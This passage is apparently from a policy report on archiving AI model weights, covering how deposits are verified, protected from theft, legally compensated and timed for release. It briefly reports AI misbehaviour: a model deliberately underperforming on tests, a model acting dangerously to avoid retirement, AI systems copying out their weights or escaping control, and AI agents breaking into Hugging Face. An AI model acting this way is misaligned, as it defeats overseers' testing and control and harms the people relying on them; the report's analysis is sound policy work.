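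The keeper therefore has to run the deposit and test it. Scores close to those in Alder's system card would rule out the zeros and most weaker models, but not a slightly altered Alder, such as one the developer had fine-tuned to fail at certain tasks.

Inspectors could also compare the deposited hash with a hash of the weights on the developer's servers, but one model can exist as several files with different hashes. In August 2026 NVIDIA (2026) published a version of Kimi K3 compressed in its own format. Its hash differs from that of Moonshot's file, even though most users would consider the two the same model. If Alder's developer used several such versions, it would also have to deposit the conversion programs, so that the keeper could make each version from the master copy and check its hash.

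Secure processors that can certify what they are running could do some of the inspectors' work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider them a promising route to proof, but the developer would have to install them. Even then, a certificate from one machine would not show that every customer's request went to a machine like it.

Once Alder goes on sale on 1 April, the keeper can send questions to the service and compare its answers with those from the deposited weights. The answers will sometimes differ even if the weights are identical. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same question, sent 1,000 times to one model with its deliberate randomness switched off, produced 80 different outputs. This can happen because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which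 can change with how busy the server is.

Comparing the general style of the answers is a weak check. Cai and colleagues report that earlier researchers had trained a program to tell different companies' models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same family with about 80%. But when they trained similar programs to distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either, because models can rarely report their own size and a hidden instruction can make them give another model's name.

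A dishonest service can also recognise test questions and send only those to the real model. *API-TAIL* (2026) makes this harder by using ordinary-looking prompts and only one answer to each. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) relies on patterns in models' answers when they are asked for something random, such as the numbers they pick most often, so each query uses only one token. But as *API-TAIL* notes, other researchers have shown that a model's identifying patterns can be faked.

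The keeper has an advantage over most outside auditors, because it holds a copy of the weights. Karvonen and colleagues show how to use one. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The inference program adds random noise to each score and outputs the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so if the developer reveals the seed, the keeper can recreate the noise exactly. For each token, the keeper then calculates:

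gap = highest value of (s + T × g) − value of (s + T × g) for the token the service produced

Here s is the score from the deposited model, g is the noise, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. Suppose the keeper's totals are 7.30 for "river", 7.28 for "stream" and 4.10 for "canal". If the service answered "stream", the gap from the highest total is 0.02, which rounding could explain. An answer of "canal" would leave a gap of 3.20, which probably has another cause. The keeper averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs known to be genuine.

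In the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the model was run as claimed. The method distinguished a model from a 4-bit compressed copy almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It was worse at detecting small changes in temperature when the two sides used different chips, as a keeper and a developer probably would. It would also miss a swap that affected only requests the keeper never saw. To reduce that risk, the keeper could choose past customer requests at random and demand their seeds, but would then need permission to read customers' conversations.

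A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, either. *One Token Is Enough* describes an audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. But Karvonen and colleagues also describe a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens. As a result, some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. A keeper running Anthropic's correct weights at the time would have found large mismatches caused by this bug.

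A developer could in principle use a "zero-knowledge" proof to show that it had used a particular model without revealing the weights, but such proofs are far too slow for now. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving that a model with 13 billion parameters produced one 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, after 23 days of preparation, and Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as that model.

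An auditor can confirm with much less work that someone still holds a file. The keeper, or the developer if it keeps the weights itself, divides the file into blocks and publishes one short fingerprint calculated from all of them. The auditor later asks for a random selection of blocks, or for a calculation that only someone with those blocks could perform, and checks the answers against the fingerprint. If 1% of the blocks are missing, a check of 460 random blocks has a 99% chance of finding at least one missing block. Smaller losses could go undetected, so the holder adds enough spare data beforehand to rebuild the file from the remaining 99%.

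These proofs show only that the file exists today, not that it holds a working model or that nobody else has a copy. An encrypted file would pass every check even if the holder had lost the key.

### Protecting the weights from theft

The main argument against an archive is the risk of theft, because a store of many developers' weights would attract the world's best-equipped thieves. The research organisation RAND (2024) drew on interviews with more than 30 experts to list 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. One is to take advantage of extra copies that are less secure. RAND also defined five security levels, based on which attackers a system can probably stop.

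| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Several proofs of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers; guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
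| SL4 | Most routine operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a fully isolated network; eight layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that Security Level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes 43 measures for reaching it by 2028 or 2029, and begins with buildings, hardware and staff because they take years to plan. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach it and warns that AI will give weaker attackers abilities they now lack. An archive of weights from every leading developer would be a natural target for a state's top-priority operation, so it would probably need SL5 from the first day.

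Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of stealing a given model from its developer and a separate 2% chance of stealing it from the archive. The archive then raises the yearly chance of at least one theft from 5% to 6.9%. But if five developers use the archive, a single break-in could take all five models. The chance to steal five models at once would also justify a more expensive attack, so the risk of theft from the archive would probably be higher than 2%.

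Leaving the training code out of the deposit would limit what a thief could learn. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that source code and documentation of any kind can reveal valuable methods, so the deposited inference code should also be as simple as possible.

Weights could be harder to steal from a sealed archive than from the developer's own data centre. RAND assumes that a commercial model has to stay online for customers, which makes it hard to isolate. A sealed deposit has no customers, so the keeper can store it on tapes or drives in a guarded vault with no network connection. This is close to what RAND recommends at SL5 for weights that are not in use. However, this kind of vault could not rely on the low cloud prices given earlier, and it would need its own computers for testing.

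Offline storage makes insiders more dangerous. RAND counts the size of frontier models as a protection, because a transfer of several terabytes over a network is easier to notice. But a current tape cartridge fits in a coat pocket and can hold 18 terabytes, enough for three 16-bit copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. The keeper would have to encrypt every tape and store the keys elsewhere.

Letting vetted researchers use the sealed model, as some proposals suggest, would bring back some of the risk of theft. Hardware that limits how fast data can leave the computer could reduce that risk. At 100 kilobits a second, the computer could send out roughly 3,000 tokens of text a second, but sending out 1.4 terabytes of weights would take about three and a half years. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves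 and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

### Who holds the keys

Governments have tried to keep master keys before. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials listen in with a stored key. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every key. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the part of the system that gave officials access, and the plan soon failed. Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and nine other computer scientists warned in 1997 that any such scheme would create a new way to reach protected data, give insiders more chances to abuse their access, and concentrate the keys in places that would attract thieves.

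Their warning about concentration applies fully to a weights archive, but other parts of the warning apply less well. The government wanted access to millions of people's calls within hours and without their knowledge, and a system that has to answer so many urgent requests is very hard to secure. An archive would hold perhaps a few dozen models and open each one on a date known in advance. However, the theft of a key could do more harm, because a stolen archive key could release a model that nobody can recall, whereas a stolen telephone key exposes one person's calls.

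RAND's SL5 benchmark also rules out any system for recovering lost keys, since attackers could use it to get in. That rule suits a company that can train a new model if it loses the old one, but it is poorly suited to an archive, which fails completely if it cannot open its own deposits.

Splitting the key reduces this problem. Using a method called secret sharing, the keeper could divide a key among five holders so that any three can rebuild it. The key is the height at which a curve crosses a vertical line, and each holder receives a different point on the curve. Three points are needed to identify the curve, because infinitely many curves of the right type pass through any two. In practice, the arithmetic uses whole numbers within a fixed range, so two points reveal nothing about the key. If each holder had a 10% chance of losing its share over ten years, the chance of losing the key would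 be about 0.9%. Under Clipper's arrangement, which required both halves of the key, it would be 19%.

The key could be split among the developer, the keeper, a court, a university and a body in another country. If three of them colluded or came under pressure from the same government, the split would offer no protection. The key also has to be reassembled on one machine when the archive opens or officials retest the model, so that machine needs as much protection as the vault.

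The safest option may be to leave the official copy of the weights with the developer. An auditor first checks that the file is the real model. The developer then gives the registry a hash of the file and regularly proves that it still holds it. This creates no new copy for thieves to target, but the public has to rely on the company to hand over the weights on the promised date. The law would also have to prevent deletion and decide what happens in a bankruptcy, since creditors might otherwise sell the weights.

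For a closed model's first year or two, when the weights are most worth stealing, audited storage with the developer looks better than a central vault. An offline copy makes more sense once equally capable models are public or the developer is in financial trouble. If the developer's security is poor, the weights are not very safe there, but even a good vault cannot fix that while the developer keeps a copy to run the model.

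Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights already covers the storage part of an archive. The promise, made on 4 November 2025 and quoted by Häggström, includes models deployed "for significant internal use", which a rule based on public release would miss. No outside party audits it, so the public has to rely on Anthropic's word that the company is keeping it.

### Compensation for opening a trade secret

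A closed model's weights probably count as a trade secret in most countries, because they are valuable, secret and carefully guarded. An archive can hold a copy under seal without ending that secrecy, but publishing the weights would end it permanently. The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, which could apply if it published the weights.

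The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). American law required pesticide makers to submit safety data before they could sell a product. Regulators could then use one company's data to assess a rival's application, and could publish some of the data. Monsanto argued that this was a taking of its property. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets were property, but decided the case on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

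Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed that such data would stay confidential, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. A 1978 amendment set out how officials might use and disclose the data, and barred rivals from using some of it for ten years. A company that submitted data after that knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell, so the government owed it no compensation for using or disclosing the data under those terms.

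A weights archive would be safest in court if it covered only models deposited after the law passed, under written rules set in advance for when it could be opened. Applying it to existing models would invite large claims for compensation. Even for new models, a court might not accept permission to sell as a fair exchange for depositing the weights. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose each brand's ingredients in order to sell there. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court described permission to sell dangerous pesticides as a valuable government benefit, but refused to treat the ordinary sale of farm produce as one.

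Nobody knows which of these a frontier model would resemble. The government could argue that a model able to break into hospital networks is more like a pesticide than a raisin. That argument would support requiring a deposit but weaken the case for ever making the weights public. A deposit would be legally safer as a condition of benefits a developer has no right to, such as public contracts or a single safety test accepted in several countries, than as a condition of all sales.

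If the government did have to pay, the amount would depend heavily on when the archive opened, because a court would value the weights as of that date. If a rival had already published an equal model, as in the Alder example, the weights might be worth fairly little. The developer would reply that they revealed methods it still used. Compensation for a single frontier model could reach hundreds of millions of dollars, which is another reason to expect long terms.

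Trade agreements add a smaller complication. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 bars each country from demanding the source code of another's software as a condition of sale, with exceptions for specific investigations. Weights may not count as source code, but the inference code deposited with them does.

### Refusing to open a deposit, or destroying it

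An archive's power to refuse to open a dangerous model would depend mostly on the wording of the law that sets it up. US officials who reveal trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime, so the law would need to explicitly allow the archive to publish models. It would also need to allow the archive to postpone publication, as in the sealed archive described earlier, where officials can delay opening if they can justify an extension.

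The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a precedent for such extensions. It lets the US government keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but officials can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation. Despite the time limit, about 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, most of them renewals. To avoid the same outcome, an archive would need outside reviewers who see the evidence and can overrule the officials. The developer should supply evidence but have no vote, since a company that wants to keep its weights secret has a reason to call them dangerous.

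Häggström thinks keeping some models sealed may not be enough. He accepts several of Anthropic's reasons for preserving weights, and thinks the possibility that a model's welfare matters deserves some caution. He rejects another of the company's reasons, that a model which expects to be retired may behave dangerously to avoid it, because he thinks nobody should deploy a model they have to appease.

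His main objection is that extreme dangers might come to light only after launch. Tests could miss them because a capable model might deliberately perform badly. If the developer then kept the weights, an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. Since he finds this plausible, he concludes that Anthropic should not have made an unconditional promise.

The objection is strong against a promise to preserve every model, but weaker against preserving models at all. Destroying the weights works only if every copy can be destroyed, which will not be possible if the model is open-weight or already stolen. It also deprives defenders of the best means of studying what went wrong. A commenter on Häggström's essay proposed keeping a dangerous model offline for safety researchers and deleting it on a fixed date. That seems sensible when people can learn to defend against the danger,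 as with a model unusually skilled at hacking. It is harder to justify for a model that could help design a pandemic virus, because the defences might take decades to develop.

Split keys would make destruction easier. If three of the five holders erased their shares, nobody could decrypt the archive's copies again, including any stolen in encrypted form. The developer would still have to wipe its own working copies, and inspectors would find it very hard to prove that none was left.

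## Theories of whom a release delay slows

Whether a release delay makes people safer depends largely on how soon attackers can find a substitute for the delayed model and whether defenders find one first. Nobody can observe this in advance, so researchers have reasoned about it with simple theories and, more recently, with mathematics.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues for making the most of the adaptation buffer instead of trying to permanently prevent dangerous AI from spreading. She was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes to keep such AI from terrorists and criminals by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

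Toner objects that although the price of training the best model keeps rising, the price of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. A government can follow the frontier by watching only the few companies with enormous data centres, but to stop novices getting help to attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year, because more of them can afford a model that is good enough. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year, until the traces in the soil make anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.

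She would therefore prepare for the spread of a dangerous ability. Governments could help power companies rework their security, and software firms could build the newest models' abilities into defensive products before attackers have the same abilities. For biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease detection. Many of these measures require only a warning that the dangerous model is coming, not access to it.

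Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort such measures by when they act. For a cyberattack on a power grid, better intruder detection makes the attack harder to attempt, AI-assisted defences make it less likely to succeed, and plans for rapid repair limit the damage if it succeeds.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay an ability's wide availability, and she supports short delays. The other is to see the ability coming sooner. Alder's buffer begins with the official tests in February. If tests on its predecessor had given clear warning of Alder's hacking ability the previous October, defenders would have gained four months with no delay to any release.

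In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical of restrictions. They think these can gain a few months at most, and call them "brittle" because they rely on a single barrier, which one breakthrough in cheap training could remove. Their main precedent is software that automatically finds flaws in other software. It has been far better than people at this for years and is free to download, yet it became mainly a tool for defence. They admit that the early internet is a much less reassuring precedent, since for a while teenagers could bring down major websites.

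These positions differ less than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions might help in the short run, and Toner doubts that even a well-used buffer would be enough if several new threats arrived at once. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. The practical problem for both positions is whether anyone will use the time to build resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to do so as uneven and largely untested.

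### Falling costs and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a given AI capability spreads to more people even though the leading companies stay ahead. Chips and training methods improve, so the same money buys a better model each year. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later another company said it could train a comparable model for a tenth of the price.

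Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this trend. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the richest developers, can train a better model on the same budget. Suppose that Alder cost $400 million and that the price of matching it fell as fast as GPT-3's did. A mid-sized company could build an equal model for $40 million two years later, and a small one could do so for $4 million two years after that. Alder's developer would meanwhile have spent another $400 million on a much better model.

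Defenders may be able to stay ahead if the leading developers sell or give them their newest models, because an attacker with a cheap copy of last year's model would then face a stronger opponent. But this advantage can disappear. On some tasks, a better model is no more useful beyond a certain point, so the followers catch up with the leaders, although the leaders could still run more copies at once. Other tasks favour attack so strongly that a better model doesn't help defenders much. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very good protein model, which may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

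These theories assume that each group spends a constant amount and uses only models it has trained itself. But the leaders have increased their spending faster than other groups, which widens the gap between them. Publishing a model's weights immediately closes the gap for that model, because others no longer need to pay for the training. A release delay therefore blocks this shortcut, while the access effect continues. How much the delay achieves depends on how long the slower routes take for each group.

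### Attackers and defenders looking for substitutes

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts these routes into a mathematical comparison. A laboratory has finished a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and has to decide how to release it. Three groups of people could use it:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds the model, or buy access to it through a middleman.
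- Opportunistic adversaries misuse whatever is easy to get, and rarely have another route.
- Defenders are the many separate people and organisations who maintain software and protect networks. They may also find a substitute, but many have little money and won't break the law to get one.

The laboratory has four options. Under controlled access, people can use the model only through a service or by special arrangement. With a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model immediately and the laboratory publishes the weights later. The laboratory can also publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with hardly any. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards, but that the safeguards still deter some opportunists and slightly hinder defenders.

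If the laboratory withholds the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time. Commey gives each group a constant rate of success, so its chance of finding one next month is the same however long it has searched. The yearly rate is s for sophisticated adversaries and d for defenders, and the average wait in years is one divided by the rate. Commey starts with s = 0.95 and d = 0.70, which give average waits of about 12.6 months for adversaries and 17 months for defenders.

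By time t, in years, adversaries have a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−st), where e is about 2.718. To compare the groups over the whole future, Commey adds up the time each can expect to have a substitute, and counts later years for less by applying a discount rate r. The adversaries' advantage from restriction is then:

advantage = (1/r) × [s/(s + r) − d/(d + r)]

Each fraction grows as its group finds substitutes faster, so the result is positive exactly when s is larger than d. Withholding the model therefore gives adversaries more access than defenders whenever adversaries find substitutes faster. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries have a substitute for 73% of the discounted future and defenders for 67%. The adversaries' advantage is about 0.18 discounted years, or roughly two months.

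Immediate release would increase opportunists' access the most. Without it, sophisticated adversaries would have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, so release would raise their chance of having access by then by 39 percentage points. It would raise defenders' chance by 50 points and opportunists' by nearly 100, because opportunists have almost no other way to get the model. So even though release would help defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, it doesn't follow that the laboratory should publish the model.

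The groups may also differ in how much they can do with the model. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model, so immediate release helps adversaries more than it helps defenders. Some of the harm from release may be permanent.

The argument for release is strongest if the adversary already has an equal model. If a foreign intelligence service has stolen a copy of Alder, withholding the model takes nothing from that service but may deprive hospitals of a tool. Even then, Commey notes, withholding could be right if it prevents enough misuse by opportunists. The faster sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, the stronger the case for release over control, but if opportunistic misuse is severe enough, control remains better however quickly they find them.

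### The chance of a head start

A defender-first window is meant to give defenders a head start on adversaries by letting them use a model before its public release. Access alone doesn't make them safer, because they still have to find the flaws in their systems and write, test and install repairs. They gain a head start only if they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public.

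Let m be the rate at which selected defenders finish, s the adversaries' rate as before, and T the length of the window in years. Defenders and adversaries are then in a race that either side can win at any moment. The chance that somebody finishes within the window is 1 − e^(−(m+s)T), since the two rates add up. Whenever the first finish comes, the chance that it belongs to the defenders is m/(m + s). Multiplying the two gives the chance of a head start:

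chance = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)T))

Commey's starting value for m is 2.5, so defenders take 0.4 years, or nearly five months, on average. For adversaries, the table shows both his starting value and a much faster rate of 3, at which they take four months on average.

| Length of window | Slower adversaries (s = 0.95) | Faster adversaries (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18% | 17% |
| 90 days | 42% | 34% |
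| 6 months | 60% | 43% |
| 1 year | 70% | 45% |
| No end date | 72% | 45% |

The adversaries' speed hardly matters in a 30-day window, because most defenders need longer than that to finish. The way to improve a short window is to help defenders work faster. If they needed one month on average instead of five, the chance of success in a 30-day window would rise to 61% against the slower adversaries. In a long window, the adversaries' speed matters a great deal. Against the faster ones, extending the window from six months to a year adds only about three percentage points to the chance of success, while everyone else waits another six months.

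The faster rate is plausible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. But that lag measures how long open-weight models take to match frontier models on standard tests. An attacker might steal a copy sooner, or take longer to make good use of a new model.

These figures also depend on the assumption of constant rates. Hardly any defender could finish on the first day, because testing and installing a repair takes time, so the 30-day results are probably too high. Rival models may also arrive after a fairly predictable gap. If adversaries always got a substitute after exactly four months, the chance for a one-year window would be 57% instead of 45%.

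The formula also describes one typical defender. If a developer gives Alder to 100 hospitals and each has a 70% chance of a head start, on average 30 will still be exposed. An attacker can look for those 30 and for the hospitals the developer never selected.

### Which policy wins in the simulations

In the full comparison, Commey scores each policy by combining benefits to users, harm from attacks and permanent losses. With the starting values, the defender-first window scores highest, at −1.07, followed by open weights with safeguards (−1.11), controlled access (−1.46) and open weights with few safeguards (−1.96). The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey capped the length at two years and warns against reading the 1.72-year figure as a recommendation.

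He then repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, varying each input across a range. He also ran it with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Settings it wins, main ranges | Settings it wins, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with few safeguards | 6.8% | 10.6% |

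With the narrower ranges, controlled access is the best policy in only 7.7% of settings. Its share quadruples between the narrowest and widest versions, although the theory is the same. These figures are shares of the settings Commey chose to examine, not the probability that a policy is best. Someone who expected severe misuse could choose ranges that favoured control.

Within Commey's main ranges, controlled access wins 25.3% of settings in the quarter where adversaries are slowest relative to defenders, and 12.9% in the quarter where they are fastest. It wins 2.5% where opportunistic misuse is lowest and 38.2% where misuse is highest. As ordinary users gain more from wider access, the share falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. The result therefore depends less on the speed of sophisticated adversaries, which dominates much of the argument about delay, than on the number of casual criminals and the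 model's usefulness to ordinary users.

The inputs to the simulations are all assumptions. Commey lists several that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders take to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm comes from people who could attack only with an easily available model. The simulations can still show which of these unknowns would change the decision.

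### What a registry would change

Under this theory, the effect of a weights archive depends on who can use the deposited weights before the archive opens. If selected defenders can use them, the archive creates a defender-first window. If the weights stay sealed, defenders gain nothing from them during the delay and have to rely on the developer's service or another model, as they would without the archive.

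The same release can give defenders a much better chance of a head start against some attackers than against others. In the Alder example, the window is 31 days for attackers who can get past the service's filters, and defenders have about an 18% chance of a head start under Commey's starting values. For attackers who need the weights, the window is 13 months and the chance is about 71%.

Access to a model through a commercial service may not be enough for defenders. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading models from commercial services. According to Commey, the services refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves, which also kept the records inside the company. Nobody knows how often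 such refusals happen, but this case suggests that defenders would benefit from a deposited model that they could run on their own machines, even after the model had gone on sale.

The risk of theft from the archive also raises s. Adding the 2% yearly chance from the earlier example to Commey's starting value lowers the chance of a head start in a one-year window by less than half a percentage point, because adversaries already have many other routes. Theft would matter much more if there were no good substitute, or if the thieves published the weights and gave the opportunists access too.

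A plain registry delays nobody, so it has no direct effect on this race. It could still lengthen the adaptation buffer if developers file their test results early and officials pass on a warning. If a government mainly wants hospitals and power companies to prepare, a prompt filing might help more than a deposit that nobody is allowed to use.

### The theory of disclosing software flaws

Computer security researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. Publishing a flaw in a program warns users but also helps attackers. Keeping the flaw secret protects users only while attackers don't know about it, and lets the program's maker put off fixing it.

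Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, analysed a case in which a public-spirited coordinator sets a protected period before disclosure and a software vendor decides when to release a repair. They found that the best period is between immediate disclosure and permanent secrecy, long enough for the vendor to write the repair but short enough to make the vendor hurry. Vendors today usually get 90 days, sometimes with another 30.

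The deadline is therefore partly a way to pressure the vendor. A fixed opening date for a weights archive could do the same to hospitals and software firms, since they would know when attackers might get the model. An easily extended deadline puts little pressure on anyone, which is another reason to make officials justify any extension. The comparison is imperfect because a single vendor can usually repair a flaw in its own program, while a new model may expose flaws in thousands of programs, some of which nobody maintains any more. The people harmed by unrepaired flaws may also have no influence over those who should repair them.

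Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, added a hacker who decides whether to search for unknown flaws, and users who decide whether an update is worth installing. He found that disclosure can be the best policy only when searching is easy for the hacker, because he will then find flaws anyway and users might as well have the update. When searching is hard, an announcement gives the hacker a flaw that he might never have found. Commey reasons similarly about an adversary who already has a substitute, since in both cases openness does least harm when secrecy was keeping little from the attacker.

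AI makes it harder to protect defenders by delaying announcements about security flaws. The delay works if attackers don't find the same flaw independently and if they need time to work it out from the published repair. According to research cited in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), AI agents can now do both quickly, and the time from repair to working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. *The Oracle's Gambit* concludes that defenders' remaining head start has to come from having a better model than the attackers, which makes the timing of model releases more important than the timing of announcements about flaws.

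### A race between repairs and attacks

Landolt and colleagues study this timing as a game in which an AI laboratory moves first. It can release a new model to everyone, give it to defenders some weeks early, or withhold it from both defenders and attackers. A defender and an attacker then compete over up to three software flaws for 48 weeks. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and send out a repair, which users take nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to build a working attack, either by finding the flaw or by working backwards from the repair once it is out.

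Each step's weekly chance of success depends on the model used. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who estimated these chances from published tests of five models. For example, an attacker who knows of a flaw has an estimated 14% chance per week of building a working attack with Claude Opus 4.6 and a 26% chance with Claude Mythos Preview.

From these estimates one can work out how long each side needs on average for a single flaw, if the attacker finds it independently.

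| Who has which model | Attacker has a working attack | Defender sends out a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the stronger model to both sides speeds up both, but it lengthens the attacker's lead from about a week and a half to three weeks. Giving it to the defender first puts the defender ahead. In the full game, this early access cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26 per week. Withholding the model from everyone gives the defender no such head start, because both sides stay with the older model. A sealed deposit has roughly the same effect if the developer doesn't offer the model as a service either.

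Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead to the defender's extra steps, but their estimates suggest this is only part of the reason. With GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models, the same calculation shows the attacker needing about 39 weeks and the defender about 35. The attacker gets ahead only with the newer models, which have improved especially fast at building attacks. If a later model improved mainly at writing and testing repairs, an equal release could favour defenders again.

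Landolt and colleagues estimate that, for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the laboratory does best by giving defenders the model 24 weeks early. When they varied their estimates within the range of disagreement among their simulated experts, some period of early access was best in 80% to 95% of cases for every pair of models. Anthropic did give selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.

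The conclusion that defenders should go first is much firmer than the figure of 24 weeks. With one flaw instead of two, the best period is 12 weeks. The best period also depends on how much the laboratory loses with each week of waiting, which Landolt and colleagues couldn't measure. They chose a value from the range where the best choice is neither immediate release nor the longest possible delay.

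They also assume that attackers have no substitute. In their game, the attacker is limited to the older model until the laboratory ends the window. Commey's theory allows for theft and rival models. At his starting rate, adversaries have about a 35% chance of getting a substitute within 24 weeks, and at the faster rate the chance is about 75%. A window of that length might still be worthwhile, but defenders could face an attacker with an equal model for much of it.

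### What the theories leave out

In both Commey's theory and Landolt and colleagues' game, the laboratory already has a finished model, so neither can show whether a rule on release would make developers less willing to build the next one. A company that expects to lose exclusive use of its weights after a year may spend less on training, or keep its best model for internal use so that the rule doesn't apply.

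Economic models of openness have a similar gap. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer who decides how open to make a general model, and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. The paper finds that the developer tends to keep a strong model closed because it earns enough from subscriptions without outside improvements. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) likewise finds that a larger lead over the best open model makes a company more likely to stay closed. But Qiu and colleagues take the initial investment as given, so their theory doesn't cover whether the developer would have paid to create the model.

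These results suggest that the developers with the biggest lead would lose most from compulsory release. Their models would also be the most valuable to a public archive. These developers would lose less if rivals had caught up before the archive opened.

Developers' interests can also differ from the public's even without any rule. Commey points out that a company selling access to a closed model earns money from restriction whether or not it makes anyone safer, so it may restrict too much. A company that publishes weights to undercut a competitor may release too much, because other people are harmed by misuse. A developer's choice of delay is therefore weak evidence of which delay is best. Landolt and colleagues likewise expect a laboratory that bears the losses from waiting to choose a shorter window than society would prefer.

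Commey also assumes that each group's search for a substitute succeeds or fails independently of the others. That may be reasonable for theft, but it is wrong for a rival's open-weight release, which reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day. If most substitutes arrive this way, adversaries have little advantage in access, and the speed at which each side can put a new model to use matters more. Commey tested a version of this case and found that, when everyone receives the weights together, immediate release with safeguards beats the defender-first window only if defenders start using the model effectively before sophisticated adversaries do. Tse and colleagues reach a similar view without the mathematics. They expect open weights to help defenders build local protections and respond faster, but to lower the overall risk only if those defences spread faster than the models improve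 and reach attackers.

Both theories also leave out leaks from the selected defenders. Giving the model to more recipients protects more hospitals and programs, but it gives thieves more places to steal it from, and a leak from one recipient may end the window.

Finally, each theory covers a single release, while a registry would delay one model after another. Defenders who get every new model early might build up staff and tools that make them faster each time, which would raise m. They might also have to start testing a new model before they finish the repairs from the last one. With a new model every four months and an average of nearly five months to deploy protection, many defenders would never catch up.

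## Measurements of how fast frontier capabilities spread

The time open-weight models take to catch up with the frontier is the closest available measure of how fast attackers could find a substitute. Several groups have estimated this lag, and most of their figures from 2026 fall between four and eight months. Much of that range comes from differences in how the groups measure the lag.

### How to compute a lag

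Epoch AI combines a model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. In an update, it put the average at four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026.

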